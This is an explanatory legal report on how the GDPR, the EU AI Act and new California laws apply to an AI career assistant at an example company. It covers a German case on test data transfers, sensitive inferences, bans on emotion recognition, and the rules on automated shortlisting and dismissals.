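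The company and its works council had signed an agreement about the test on 3 July 2017. It prohibited using Workday for personnel management, including appraisals, during the test. An annex limited the data the company could transfer to each employee's name, group personnel number, telephone number, start dates in the company and the group, place of work, company name, and work telephone number and email address. The parties extended the agreement until a final one replaced it in January 2019.

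MK, who chaired the works council, discovered that K GmbH had transferred much more about him, including his private contact details, pay and contract terms, national insurance and tax numbers, nationality and marital status. He sued for access to information, deletion of data and compensation, but only the compensation claim remained by the time the case reached the highest court. He argued that invented data would have been enough for a test and that the company had in any case exceeded its own agreement. K GmbH replied that it had acted lawfully and that MK had not shown any harm.

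Two German courts rejected MK's claim for €3,000. Heuking's *Damages under the GDPR due to testing of cloud-based HR Software* (2025), another law firm's account, reports that the regional court did not regard his loss of control over his data as sufficient damage. He then went to the Federal Labour Court, which paused the case in September 2022 and asked the EU's Court of Justice two main questions. The first was whether a works agreement has to comply with the whole GDPR or only with the safeguards in Article 88. The second was whether employers and works councils have some discretion, largely free of court review, to decide what processing is necessary.

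K GmbH objected that these questions were irrelevant, because MK was complaining that the company had exceeded the agreement, not that the agreement was unlawful. The Court of Justice of the EU answered them anyway on 19 December 2024. It held that an agreement under Article 88 must also meet the GDPR's general principles, its requirement of a legal basis and its rules on special category data. The Court reasoned that otherwise Article 88, which exists to protect employees, could be used to avoid the rest of the GDPR.

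On the second question, the Court accepted that employers and works councils usually know the workplace well enough to judge what it needs. But they must not make compromises, "on the basis of economic or practical considerations", that weaken employees' protection. National courts must therefore be able to fully review whether the processing is necessary, and must disregard any part of an agreement that breaches the GDPR.

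The Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) applied this on 8 May 2025 in *8 AZR 209/21*. It held that K GmbH had not needed to transfer data that was not on the agreed list, so legitimate interests did not cover the transfer. MK's loss of control over that data counted as damage. The court ordered the company to pay him €200 plus interest from 26 May 2018. He had to pay 14/15 of the costs of both appeals and all the costs of the first hearing, because he had won only a fifteenth of what he claimed.

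The German court did not decide whether the ten agreed items were lawful. Heuking notes that MK told the court at the hearing that he was not challenging the agreement itself. The case is therefore clear about data outside an agreement, but it does not show how strictly German courts will review data that an agreement covers.

The sum is small, but a faulty transfer usually affects the whole workforce. If all 1,500 of Tallenbach's German employees could claim €200 each, the total would be €300,000.

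Based on the case, Tallenbach should test the assistant with invented employees, as MK argued K GmbH should have done. Its works agreement should list each kind of data and its purpose, and somebody should compare the list with what the system imports, because a vendor's standard import may include fields that nobody discussed. If a flight-risk score fails the necessity or balancing step, the works council's agreement cannot make it lawful.

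### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Two of these changes could directly affect staff profiling. The part of the package on the AI Act became law in July 2026, but the part on the GDPR has not.

The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if another organisation could. Suppose Tallenbach sends its vendor a file of skill levels in which Kern appears only as "K-417", and keeps the list matching codes to names in Germany. Only Tallenbach could identify her, so the vendor might treat the file as outside the GDPR.

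The other change, a new Article 88c, would have confirmed that organisations can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems, as ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains. AI developers already rely on this basis, but lawyers dispute how far it covers training on personal data.

#### Arguments for and against

Supporters of the proposal mainly argue that the present rules cost too much. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement*, which several technology associations signed, describes Europe's digital rules as overlapping, fragmented and often contradictory, and says their unnecessary costs hold back innovation. Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main employers' federation, took a similar view. When the member states began to remove parts of the proposal, its *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* called this a step in completely the wrong direction.

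Employers could argue that a clear rule on AI would reduce their need for legal advice, and that a vendor holding only coded records poses less risk to staff. The second argument has some merit, because replacing names with codes does protect people if someone breaks into the vendor's systems, and a lighter legal burden might encourage more employers to use codes.

The objections from labour lawyers and unions concern what happens to the data after it leaves the employer. *Everywhere at Once*, a post on a Wolters Kluwer legal blog, warns that AI vendors could keep employees' data and use it to train management software outside the GDPR. It also raises the possibility that employers could exploit the three-way relationship with staff and vendors to claim that the data is not personal. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that a European Trade Union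 Institute study found the proposal would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU.

Critics also dispute the promise of legal certainty. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, points out that data often passes through a chain of companies, and each could reach a different conclusion about the same file. If Tallenbach and its vendor disagreed on whether the data was Kern's, she would find it hard to know whom to ask about it.

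Career tools raise a difficulty that does not appear in the example of K-417. A list of skill levels may reveal little about who someone is, but if a service engineer mentions her treatment in the spring during a chat, anyone who knows the team could identify her. Language models can infer so much from ordinary text that a vendor storing coded chats would struggle to show that it could not identify the writers.

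The dispute over AI and legitimate interests matters more to a vendor that wants to train its models on employees' data than to an employer that only uses a career tool. Tallenbach can already rely on legitimate interests for course recommendations, and an AI-specific rule would not make a flight-risk score any more necessary.

#### Where the proposal stands

The member states changed their position several times in the Council of the EU. They opposed the new definition from February 2026, and by April they also opposed Article 88c, the AI rule, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. A compromise text of 21 May removed both, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports. In June a group of countries led by Germany asked for more time, and the Council postponed its decision. AAVIT's *Digital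 Omnibus* lists eight of these countries. By September the Irish presidency had brought the AI rule back.

The Council agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026 that leaves the wording of the definition of personal data unchanged, as the EU's data protection authorities had wanted. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, had warned that the Commission's version "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

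A new Article 25a keeps part of the idea. Under the Council's text, coded data is not personal for a third party that cannot identify the person behind it, but a company that processes data on another's behalf always remains subject to the GDPR (Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*). Tallenbach's vendor would therefore remain subject to the GDPR while it ran the assistant on Tallenbach's instructions. The negotiators should settle whether the vendor could avoid the GDPR by keeping a coded copy for its own purposes. Until they do, employers should forbid such copies by contract.

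The AI rule is now Article 88bis. The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the rule would make processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful and let companies' profits override people's rights. Cornelißen reads it more narrowly because it refers to the existing legal basis of legitimate interests, which includes the balancing step. This reading fits the wording better, though a court might give AI more weight in the balance once the law names it. noyb is more convincing when it says that the safeguards in the text mostly repeat duties organisations already have.

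The package would also make it easier for companies to refuse data access requests that they consider unfounded or excessive. This would matter at work, where Turki notes that Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights. The Council would allow health data and other special category data in AI training material, but only if it got there incidentally. Developers would have to delete such data when they found it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the system's answers.

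Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The German government had asked for an assessment of the effects and complained that the text protected trade secrets too weakly, so its vote does not mean that it wanted stronger protection for staff.

The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can negotiate with the Council and the Commission only after that. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to gdpr-omnibus.eu's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the political groups were still far apart in October. Until the three institutions agree, Tallenbach has to design its assistant for the current GDPR.

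## Inferences about health, emotions, beliefs and union activity

Tallenbach can rely on legitimate interests to recommend courses, but not to store what Jutta Kern wrote about her medical treatment. Article 9 of the GDPR gives health data and several other kinds of data extra protection, and a company's business interests are not a ground for using them. The EU's AI Act and a new California law also restrict software that infers how workers feel. Their restrictions differ, so a tool that infers mood from typed messages could be legal under the AI Act but illegal in California.

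### What Article 9 protects

Special category data reveals someone's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also includes genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. Health data covers physical and mental health and any medical care a person receives. Kern's remark about her treatment is therefore special category data as soon as she sends it, before the software infers anything.

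Article 9 prohibits processing this data unless one of ten exceptions applies. The organisation also needs a legal basis under Article 6.

| Exception | Could it cover Kern's chat? |
|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Possibly, if she can refuse the chat without disadvantage |
| Rights and duties under employment and social security law | No; it covers tasks such as sick pay |
| Vital interests of someone unable to consent | No, because Kern can consent |
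| Non-profit bodies with political, religious or union aims | No; a union could use it for its own membership list |
| Data the person has clearly made public | No, because the chat is private |
| Legal claims | Only for messages that matter in a dispute |
| Substantial public interest, under a specific law | No |
| Health care and occupational medicine, under professional secrecy | No; the company doctor could use it |
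| Public health, under a specific law | No |
| Archiving, research and statistics, under a specific law | No, because the chat exists to advise her |

That leaves explicit consent, which Tallenbach can ask for together with the consent it already requests before someone uses the chat. The consent statement has to expressly mention health and other sensitive data. That consent would cover answering Kern's question about travel, but not guessing at her illness or telling her manager about it.

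Her consent also covers only her own data. If she writes that she wants regular hours because her mother has dementia, Tallenbach holds health data about her mother, who has never heard of the assistant. A consent screen cannot solve this, so the software has to remove such details.

The planned reform of the GDPR is unlikely to help much. *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (Newman, 2025) reports that the European Commission dropped a change to the treatment of sensitive data from its final proposal in November 2025. The planned exception for AI training data would not help Tallenbach, which does not need to train a model to answer Kern.

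### Sensitive facts that somebody can deduce

People often reveal sensitive facts without stating them. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered this in case C-184/20, *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022). Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and the authorities published the declarations online. A man identified as OT did not file a declaration, which would have included his partner's name, and challenged the penalty.

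Readers could work out OT's sexual orientation from the partner's name, even though a name is not sensitive in itself. As ZWP online reports, the Court held that data falls within the special categories if it can reveal a person's sexual orientation through an "intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". It also found that publishing the partner's name went beyond what was strictly necessary. The law firm Wiggin notes that a general reference to the other people involved would have served the purpose.

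Nobody knows exactly how far this reasoning extends to a career chat. Language models can guess a great deal from ordinary text, so a very literal reading would make almost every message special category data. But the step from a partner's name to a person's sexual orientation is short and leads to a specific conclusion. Three requests that Kern might make show the difference:

- She wants less travel. She might have young children, a bad back or a dislike of hotels, so the request alone reveals nothing about her health.
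- She wants to know which sites are within walking distance of a dialysis centre. She has not mentioned an illness, but most readers would infer one. The ruling very probably covers this request.
- She doesn't want to work on Friday evenings. This could point to her religion or to a weekly football match.

The third case depends largely on what the tool does with the request. If the assistant only removes vacancies with Friday shifts, Tallenbach is handling a scheduling preference. If it adds "probably religious" to her profile, it has created data about her beliefs. The label would probably be special category data even if it were wrong, because a manager who read it might still treat her differently.

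Deleting the obvious fields is therefore not enough. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* warns that organisations must also check whether their software uses proxies (harmless-looking data that stands in for something sensitive). It also says that machine learning makes such inferences hard to remove. Since Tallenbach cannot predict what employees will write, it should treat all chat text as special category data. This adds little work, because Tallenbach needs consent for the chat anyway.

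### The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies both to companies that sell such systems and to employers that use them, so Tallenbach and its vendor could each break it.

*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, count satisfaction and embarrassment as emotions, along with anger and sadness. Under the guidelines, a vendor cannot avoid the ban by calling anger an "attitude", and software may register that an employee is smiling but not conclude that she is happy. The guidelines do not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, so software that detected tiredness in Kern's voice would not break this ban,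 though the result could still be health data under the GDPR.

The Commission interprets both exceptions narrowly. The medical exception covers therapeutic uses of certified medical devices, but not systems that look for burnout or depression among staff. The safety exception covers the protection of life and health, but not property. For example, an employer could monitor the concentration of a worker who handles dangerous chemicals, but could not reuse the data to judge her performance. A career tool that measured motivation or job satisfaction would fit neither exception.

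The guidelines are more lenient about training. A call centre may analyse the emotions in employees' voices for their personal training if personnel staff do not see the results and the results cannot affect assessment or promotion. A vendor might cite this to defend a feature that tells Kern how nervous she sounds in a practice interview. But the same product also recommends people for jobs, so Tallenbach would have to prove that the two functions share no data, and leaving the feature out is simpler.

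#### Why typed text generally falls outside the ban

The Commission reads the ban in Article 5(1)(f) as limited to inferences from biometric data, although the article does not mention such data. It takes this limit from Article 3(39), which defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. The Commission applies this definition to the ban for consistency with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition, which also use it. Under the Act, biometric data comes from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as face, voice, posture, heartbeat or way of typing.

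In its guidelines, the European Commission says the ban covers software that infers emotions from keystrokes, but not software that analyses the tone of a written article. An article is different from a private message to a career coach, but the Commission also says more generally that the ban does not cover emotion inference without biometric data. If Kern writes that she is fed up with hotels, the ban therefore does not stop the assistant from inferring frustration from her words, but it does prohibit inferring it from her typing speed.

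Spoken chats need more care because tone of voice is biometric data, although a transcript would probably count as text. The Commission also includes intentions in the ban, so a flight-risk score that used employees' voices in recorded calls to predict who planned to resign could be prohibited. A score that used absences and performance ratings would not fall under the ban.

The European Commission's reading is open to challenge because its guidelines do not bind courts, as it acknowledges, and the CJEU has the final word. A worker could argue that the wording of Article 5(1)(f) covers every AI system that infers emotions, and that the imbalance of power behind the ban is the same whether software analyses a voice or a message. The Commission's best reply is that one Act should not give emotion recognition two meanings. An employer that infers mood from chats therefore takes some legal risk.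 It must also justify the processing under the GDPR, and Tallenbach does not need to know Kern's mood to find her a job with less travel.

Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act is also limited to biometric data. It bans systems that use such data to deduce a person's race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Software may not infer Kern's religion from her profile photo, for example. If it inferred from her messages that she belonged to a union, this ban would not apply, but Article 9 of the GDPR would.

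National laws and collective agreements may protect workers better than the AI Act does. Tallenbach's works council could therefore ask for a clause that also bans mood analysis of typed text.

### California's AB 1883

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026, along with three other laws on AI and surveillance at work, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). AB 1883 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026), and covers public and private employers.

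Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), an employer may not use a "workplace surveillance tool" that uses AI to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state. It also may not use one to collect neural data, which are measurements of nervous system activity, such as brain waves recorded by a headset. The ban on emotion recognition does not refer to biometric data, so it can apply to inferences from written words.

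#### Exceptions and enforcement

One exception covers work on aircraft, national security, the military, space and defence, but only where a federal law, regulation or contract makes the tool reasonably necessary. Tallenbach makes laboratory instruments, so it could use this exception only for a federal contract of that kind.

The wording on safety is less clear. The law does not prohibit a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. An employer could read this as permitting emotion recognition for safety. Barnes & Thornburg reads it as allowing safety tools only if they do not do what the law bans. The legislative history gives some support to the employer's reading, because earlier drafts expressly denied the safety exception to AI that inferred emotions, and lawmakers later deleted that condition. A career tool has no safety purpose,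 so neither reading would help Tallenbach.

The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $500 per violation, and a court can also order an employer to stop the violations. If each of Tallenbach's 500 Californian employees counted as one violation, the maximum would be $250,000. If each mood label counted separately, ten labels per employee would raise it to $2.5 million.

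Employees probably cannot sue under the law. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* reports that amendments in the Senate Appropriations Committee removed that right. One clause still names employees among those who may recover a penalty, so the point could be disputed, but complaining to the Labor Commissioner is safer for a worker.

#### What lawmakers removed

The bill was much broader when the Assembly first debated it. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) shows the text of each version. The original draft banned emotion, face and gait recognition, except for using faces to unlock devices or secure areas. It also banned inferences about workers' protected activities, such as organising a union, and protected characteristics, such as religion or disability.

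The original draft defined emotion recognition as the analysis of biometric data and physical state, so in this respect it was narrower than the final law. An amendment in April removed that limit. In July the Senate version reduced the list to emotional states and neural data. In August lawmakers removed independent contractors from the bill's coverage and deleted the right to sue. They also replaced a ban on AI "capable of" inferring emotions, which could have made almost any modern chatbot illegal, with a ban on using AI for that purpose.

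The text of the law is more reliable than summaries of it. A summary on the GovBuddy page, dated two days after the governor signed the bill, still lists the bans on inferring union activity and religious beliefs.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026) records arguments for and against those bans. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, cited a company that claimed it could create a "union vulnerability index" from employee surveys and other data. Business groups replied that a security camera cannot switch itself off during a strike, and that staff often volunteer their religion or health status in surveys.

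The employers had a good point about cameras, because a tool can record union activity without anyone looking for it. Their point about surveys is weaker, because storing an answer an employee has given is not inference. Lawmakers could have kept the ban on inference and expressly allowed voluntary answers, but they removed the ban. If software infers that one of Tallenbach's Californian engineers supports a union, AB 1883 does not apply, although other laws may.

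#### Could a career chat be a surveillance tool?

The definition covers any application that collects employees' data, activities or communications by means other than direct observation by a person, as a career chat does. It expressly extends beyond the law's examples and does not require secrecy, although Tallenbach could object that "surveillance" suggests watching people, that the examples include cameras and location tracking, and that Kern's Californian colleagues choose what to type. While the bill was under debate, local governments complained that its wording could reach workplace messaging services such as Teams and Slack. An employer should therefore assume that a career chat is covered.

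The chat is illegal only if the employer uses its AI to recognise, infer or predict emotional states. A dashboard that marks a Californian engineer as "frustrated" would very probably break the law, even if the software analysed only his typed words. If the chatbot merely replies "that sounds frustrating", a breach is less certain. The model has recognised an emotion in some sense, but Tallenbach is using it to give career advice and keeps no record of his mood. The change from "capable of" to actual use supports the employer.

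Products that coach staff on how they speak are another difficult case. HR Dive describes Burger King's "Patty", an assistant in employees' headsets that detects phrases associated with friendliness. The company calls it a coaching tool. Counting how often someone says "thank you" need not involve inferring their feelings, but scoring how cheerful they seem would.

### Platform workers have stronger protection

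The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who work through digital labour platforms, such as delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers, whether or not they are employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state or about private conversations, including those with other workers and their representatives. It also bars them from predicting whether workers will exercise rights such as joining a union and from inferring their health, beliefs or union membership.

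These bans apply even when no biometric data is used, so a platform could not lawfully infer a rider's mood from typed messages. They don't protect Kern, because Tallenbach is not a labour platform, but a works council could copy them into an agreement. The ban on predicting union activity would be especially useful, since AB 1883 no longer contains an equivalent and the AI Act's ban covers only biometric data.

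### What Tallenbach does with Kern's remark

The table shows how the main rules treat conclusions that software might draw about Kern or a Californian colleague.

| Inference | AI Act, as the Commission reads it | Article 9 GDPR | AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustration, from typed words | Outside the ban | Usually not covered | Probably banned |
| Frustration, from voice or typing rhythm | Banned | Usually not covered | Probably banned |
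| Illness, from typed words | Outside the ban | Banned without an exception | Outside the ban, unless the tool also infers emotions |
| Union membership, from typed words | Outside the ban | Banned without an exception | Outside the ban |

Tallenbach runs one assistant for both countries, so it is easier to follow the strictest rule in each row than to maintain two versions. It can follow the strictest rules in four ways.

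The assistant reads the whole message to answer it, then keeps only what the job search needs, such as "wants less travel". Because the filter has to process health details to find them, the consent request should mention this step. The filter should also remove details about other people, such as a parent's illness. It won't catch everything, and indirect clues, such as a mention of a dialysis centre, are the hardest to find.

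The vendor should filter the message before it reaches the chat log, the audit log or the assistant's memory, so that the rest is not stored. If the vendor cannot do this, Tallenbach should keep the text only until the conversation ends. An employee who wants a record can save her own copy.

The tool should not infer mood, health, beliefs or union activity. The profile should have no fields for them, and the contract should forbid the vendor from creating such labels. Tallenbach can test for hidden effects with pairs of invented employees whose chats differ in one sentence, such as a mention of a union meeting. If the employees who mention the meeting consistently rank lower, the tool is using the remark even though no label appears. The test needs many pairs, because a single pair could differ by chance, and several kinds of remark.

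Kern's manager should see her travel preference only if she chooses to share it, and should never see the reason for it. The assistant can show her how to contact the company doctor or a confidential adviser without telling anyone. If she needs Tallenbach to adjust her job because of her health, she can ask the personnel department directly. Employment law gives the company a legal ground for handling that request, and staff can keep it out of the career tool.

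## When a profile affects promotion, pay or work

Suppose Tallenbach advertises the service planner job on its intranet and 40 employees apply, including Jutta Kern. The assistant sorts the applications by match score, and the hiring manager reads the top five and chooses one of them. Nobody at the company reads the other 35 applications, so Tallenbach rejects those applicants based on the ranking alone. It might still describe the ranking as advice because the manager made the final choice.

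Small differences in such a list can affect who is considered. Kern scores 0.82, while the applicants in fifth and sixth place score 0.81 and 0.80. The manager never hears of the sixth applicant, although a gap of 0.01 is almost no evidence of who would do the job better. Kern is in the top five only because she confirmed the management skill that the assistant inferred from her remark about the rota.

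Managers rely on such lists to save time. At five minutes each, 40 applications take three hours and 20 minutes to read, and five take 25 minutes.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people a right not to face decisions that software makes alone, for example from a profile, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Thomas Helbing's commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, links this right to human dignity because it protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision.

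Despite the word "right", the rule is a prohibition in principle. Employees do not have to object before it protects them.

A dismissal clearly has legal effects. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example of similarly significant effects, and the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines include decisions that deny someone a job opportunity. Rejecting an internal application fits both descriptions. A course suggestion normally does not, because Kern can ignore it and choose another course.

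### When a score counts as a decision

An employer can point out that a manager makes the final choice. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells companies scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to send her the data it held on her and delete the entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

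The Court held that the score could itself be the decision, because "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a probability. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. A score therefore falls under Article 22 if someone else "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person scored.

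The Court also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score. The bank could not have explained it, because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

Tallenbach's shortlist falls under Article 22 even without this ruling, at least for the 35 applicants left off it, because no human read their applications or took any part in rejecting them. A manager read the other five applications and could choose any of them, so she made the decision among those five.

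The ruling matters more if the manager opens all 40 applications, sees a score beside each name and picks the highest scorer almost every time. A person then takes part in each decision, but the score may still determine the result. The Court did not say how often a decision-maker must follow a score before she "draws strongly" on it.

Tallenbach could reply that SCHUFA involved three parties, while here one company produces the score and makes the choice. Kern can ask Tallenbach about both, so the gap in legal protection that worried the Court does not arise. A court might accept this distinction and treat the score as preparation for the manager's decision. However, the Court also based its broad reading of "decision" on the wording of Article 22 and the GDPR's preamble, which do not depend on the number of parties, so Tallenbach should assume that the ruling applies.

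### Exceptions to the prohibition

Article 22 allows solely automated decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has given explicit consent.

The Working Party accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to draw up a shortlist before offering anyone a contract. Tallenbach has 40 applications, which one manager can read in an afternoon. It also knows of no law that authorises its shortlist. Applicants are unlikely to consent freely, because they would fear that refusing could lose them the job.

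Even where the contract or consent exception applies, the employer must let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Automated decisions may be based on health data or other special category data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and with suitable safeguards in either case. This is another reason for Tallenbach to filter Kern's remark about her treatment out of the profile.

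In the pending Digital Omnibus reform package, the European Commission also proposed loosening the contract exception. Automation could count as necessary even if a person could have made the same decision, which would weaken the argument about the 40 applications. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early Council draft appeared to drop the changes to Article 22.

### The UK's replacement for Article 22

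The UK is now more permissive. Under the *Data Use and Access Act 2025*, an employer may automate significant decisions if it informs people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Such decisions remain prohibited when they use special category data, unless they meet stricter conditions, such as explicit consent.

The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can add detail through regulations.

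If Tallenbach opened a British office, the top-five shortlist could therefore be lawful there with the right safeguards, though it would probably be unlawful in Germany. Tallenbach would have to tell British applicants whose applications no one had read about the automated decision and give them a way to get a person to look at their application. A company that uses one process in both countries should follow the German standard.

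### When a career tool is high-risk under the AI Act

The GDPR rule applies to individual decisions, while the AI Act regulates AI systems and places the heaviest duties on those classed as "high-risk". A vendor or employer has to work out the classification in the right order, because the rule on profiling is easy to misread.

Annex III lists sensitive uses, and point 4 covers employment. It includes systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, such as software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. It also includes systems intended for making decisions on promotion, dismissal or the terms of a working relationship, for allocating tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, and for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour.

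A system on this list can escape the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four limited jobs:

- a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a standard format;
- improving work that a person has already finished, such as correcting the grammar of a manager's feedback;
- detecting patterns or deviations in earlier human decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result;
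- preparing for an assessment, for example by translating an application.

These exemptions do not apply to systems that profile people. A talent marketplace profiles employees by comparing their skills and interests with jobs, so it cannot be exempt. Tallenbach's assistant ranks applicants for internal jobs, which puts it on the Annex III list and makes it high-risk.

The rule on profiling applies only to systems already listed in Annex III. A music service, for example, profiles its listeners without being high-risk. Whether a career tool is high-risk therefore depends on whether its intended use falls under Annex III.

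#### A tool that only suggests courses

A vendor of a simple course recommender has a good argument that its product is outside Annex III. Suggesting a course does not promote anyone, change a contract or assign work. If Kern can ignore the suggestion without her manager finding out, and can book any other course, nobody has made a decision about her. Under the Act, classification also depends on the use the vendor intends, as shown in its instructions and sales material, so an employer's possible misuse does not by itself change it.

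A worker could answer that a tool has to evaluate people to suggest courses. If it rates Kern two out of five for data analysis and tracks whether the rating rises, it comes close to evaluating her performance. Courses can also affect careers. When a leadership course is an unwritten condition for promotion, an employee who never receives the suggestion may never become a candidate. The Act's preamble justifies the employment category partly because such systems can affect people's career prospects.

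The vendor has the better case if the tool uses job titles and completed courses, shows its suggestions only to the employee and leaves every course open to everyone. The worker's case becomes stronger if the tool estimates skill levels and managers can see them. If Tallenbach has ten places on a leadership course and the tool chooses who gets them, it probably belongs on the list.

An employer can also make a tool high-risk by using it for a new purpose. If Tallenbach bought a course recommender that was not high-risk and then used its skill levels to choose whom to promote, it would change the tool's intended purpose and take on a provider's duties under Article 25 of the Act. It could hardly meet those duties without access to the vendor's code and training data.

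A vendor that considers its Annex III system exempt must still document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Lewis Silkin reports that the registration duty survived the negotiations despite the Commission's attempt to abolish it. Tallenbach can ask for the documented reasons before buying. A vendor that claims an exemption for software that ranks people by skill has probably overlooked the rule on profiling.

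#### Duties and dates

The table lists the main duties for a high-risk career tool.

| Subject | Vendor (provider) | Employer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Identify and reduce them throughout the product's life | Monitor the tool; suspend it and report serious risks |
| Data | Use relevant, representative data and check it for bias | Enter data that is relevant and representative for the purpose |
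| Human oversight | Design the tool so that people can understand and override its results | Give this task to trained people with the authority to act |
| Records | Write technical documentation and build in automatic logs | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Information | Supply instructions that explain accuracy and limits | Follow the instructions; inform staff and their representatives |
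| Market access | Assess conformity with the Act and register the system | Check that the vendor has done so |

These duties start on 2 December 2027 under the amending regulation of July 2026. According to Orrick, a system that was on the EU market before the start date has to comply only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards.

Tallenbach rented its assistant in 2026, so the high-risk duties might not apply to it even in 2028. The company should not rely on this, because the vendor updates the software regularly and a large change could end the exception. Tallenbach can write the employer's duties into its own procedures now and require the vendor by contract to meet the rest. The exception does not affect the GDPR, so the shortlist has to comply with Article 22 from its first day.

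### California's SB 947

California's Senate Bill 947 requires human review when employers use software to discipline or dismiss people. Governor Newsom has signed it, and it applies from 1 July 2027. The bill text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) covers any "automated decision system" whose scores, classifications or recommendations assist or replace human judgment and materially affect people. A match score or an inferred skill level fits that definition.

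An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information, such as the employee's work, personnel file or manager's evaluations, or with the data behind the system's output. If the person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

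The employer must then give the employee a separate written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must disclose that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the result. It must also name a human contact and explain that the employer may not retaliate against employees who use their rights under the law.

Suppose Tallenbach has to dismiss 25 of its 500 Californian employees and the assistant ranks everyone by skill level. If the company simply dismisses the bottom 25, it breaks the law. If a personnel officer checks each of the 25 scores against the employee's recent work and finds four employees whose strong evaluations contradict their scores, Tallenbach cannot use those four scores. It must send a notice to each person it dismisses mainly because of a score.

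The corroboration rule is weak when a reviewer checks a score against the same data that produced it, because the check can repeat any mistake in that data. If the skills record wrongly omits an engineer's training in laser equipment, both the score and the check will show that she lacks it. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) advises employers to have a trained person review the recommendation and to document the review. That review would be more useful if the reviewer consulted sources outside the tool.

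SB 947 does not define "solely" or "primarily". Mintz (2025) noticed the same omission in an earlier bill, SB 7, and expected the terms' meaning to depend on the decision and the type of system. This uncertainty is a problem for the employer because the burden of proof shifts to it once someone shows that it used a system for a disciplinary decision. The employer must then show that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules, which would be difficult without records of its reasoning.

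The penalty is $500 per violation, so an employer that unlawfully dismissed 25 workers might owe only $12,500 in penalties if each dismissal counted as one violation. Courts can also order other remedies, and the Labor Commissioner can order temporary relief during an investigation. Lawmakers removed a clause that would have let workers sue for damages.

#### What SB 947 leaves out

The rules on human review do not cover promotion, pay or job assignments. SB 7 as introduced covered hiring and promotion, according to *McNerney Introduces the ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2025 (California Federation of Labor Unions, 2026). Xinhua reports that the federation sponsored SB 947 to keep humans in control, while the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

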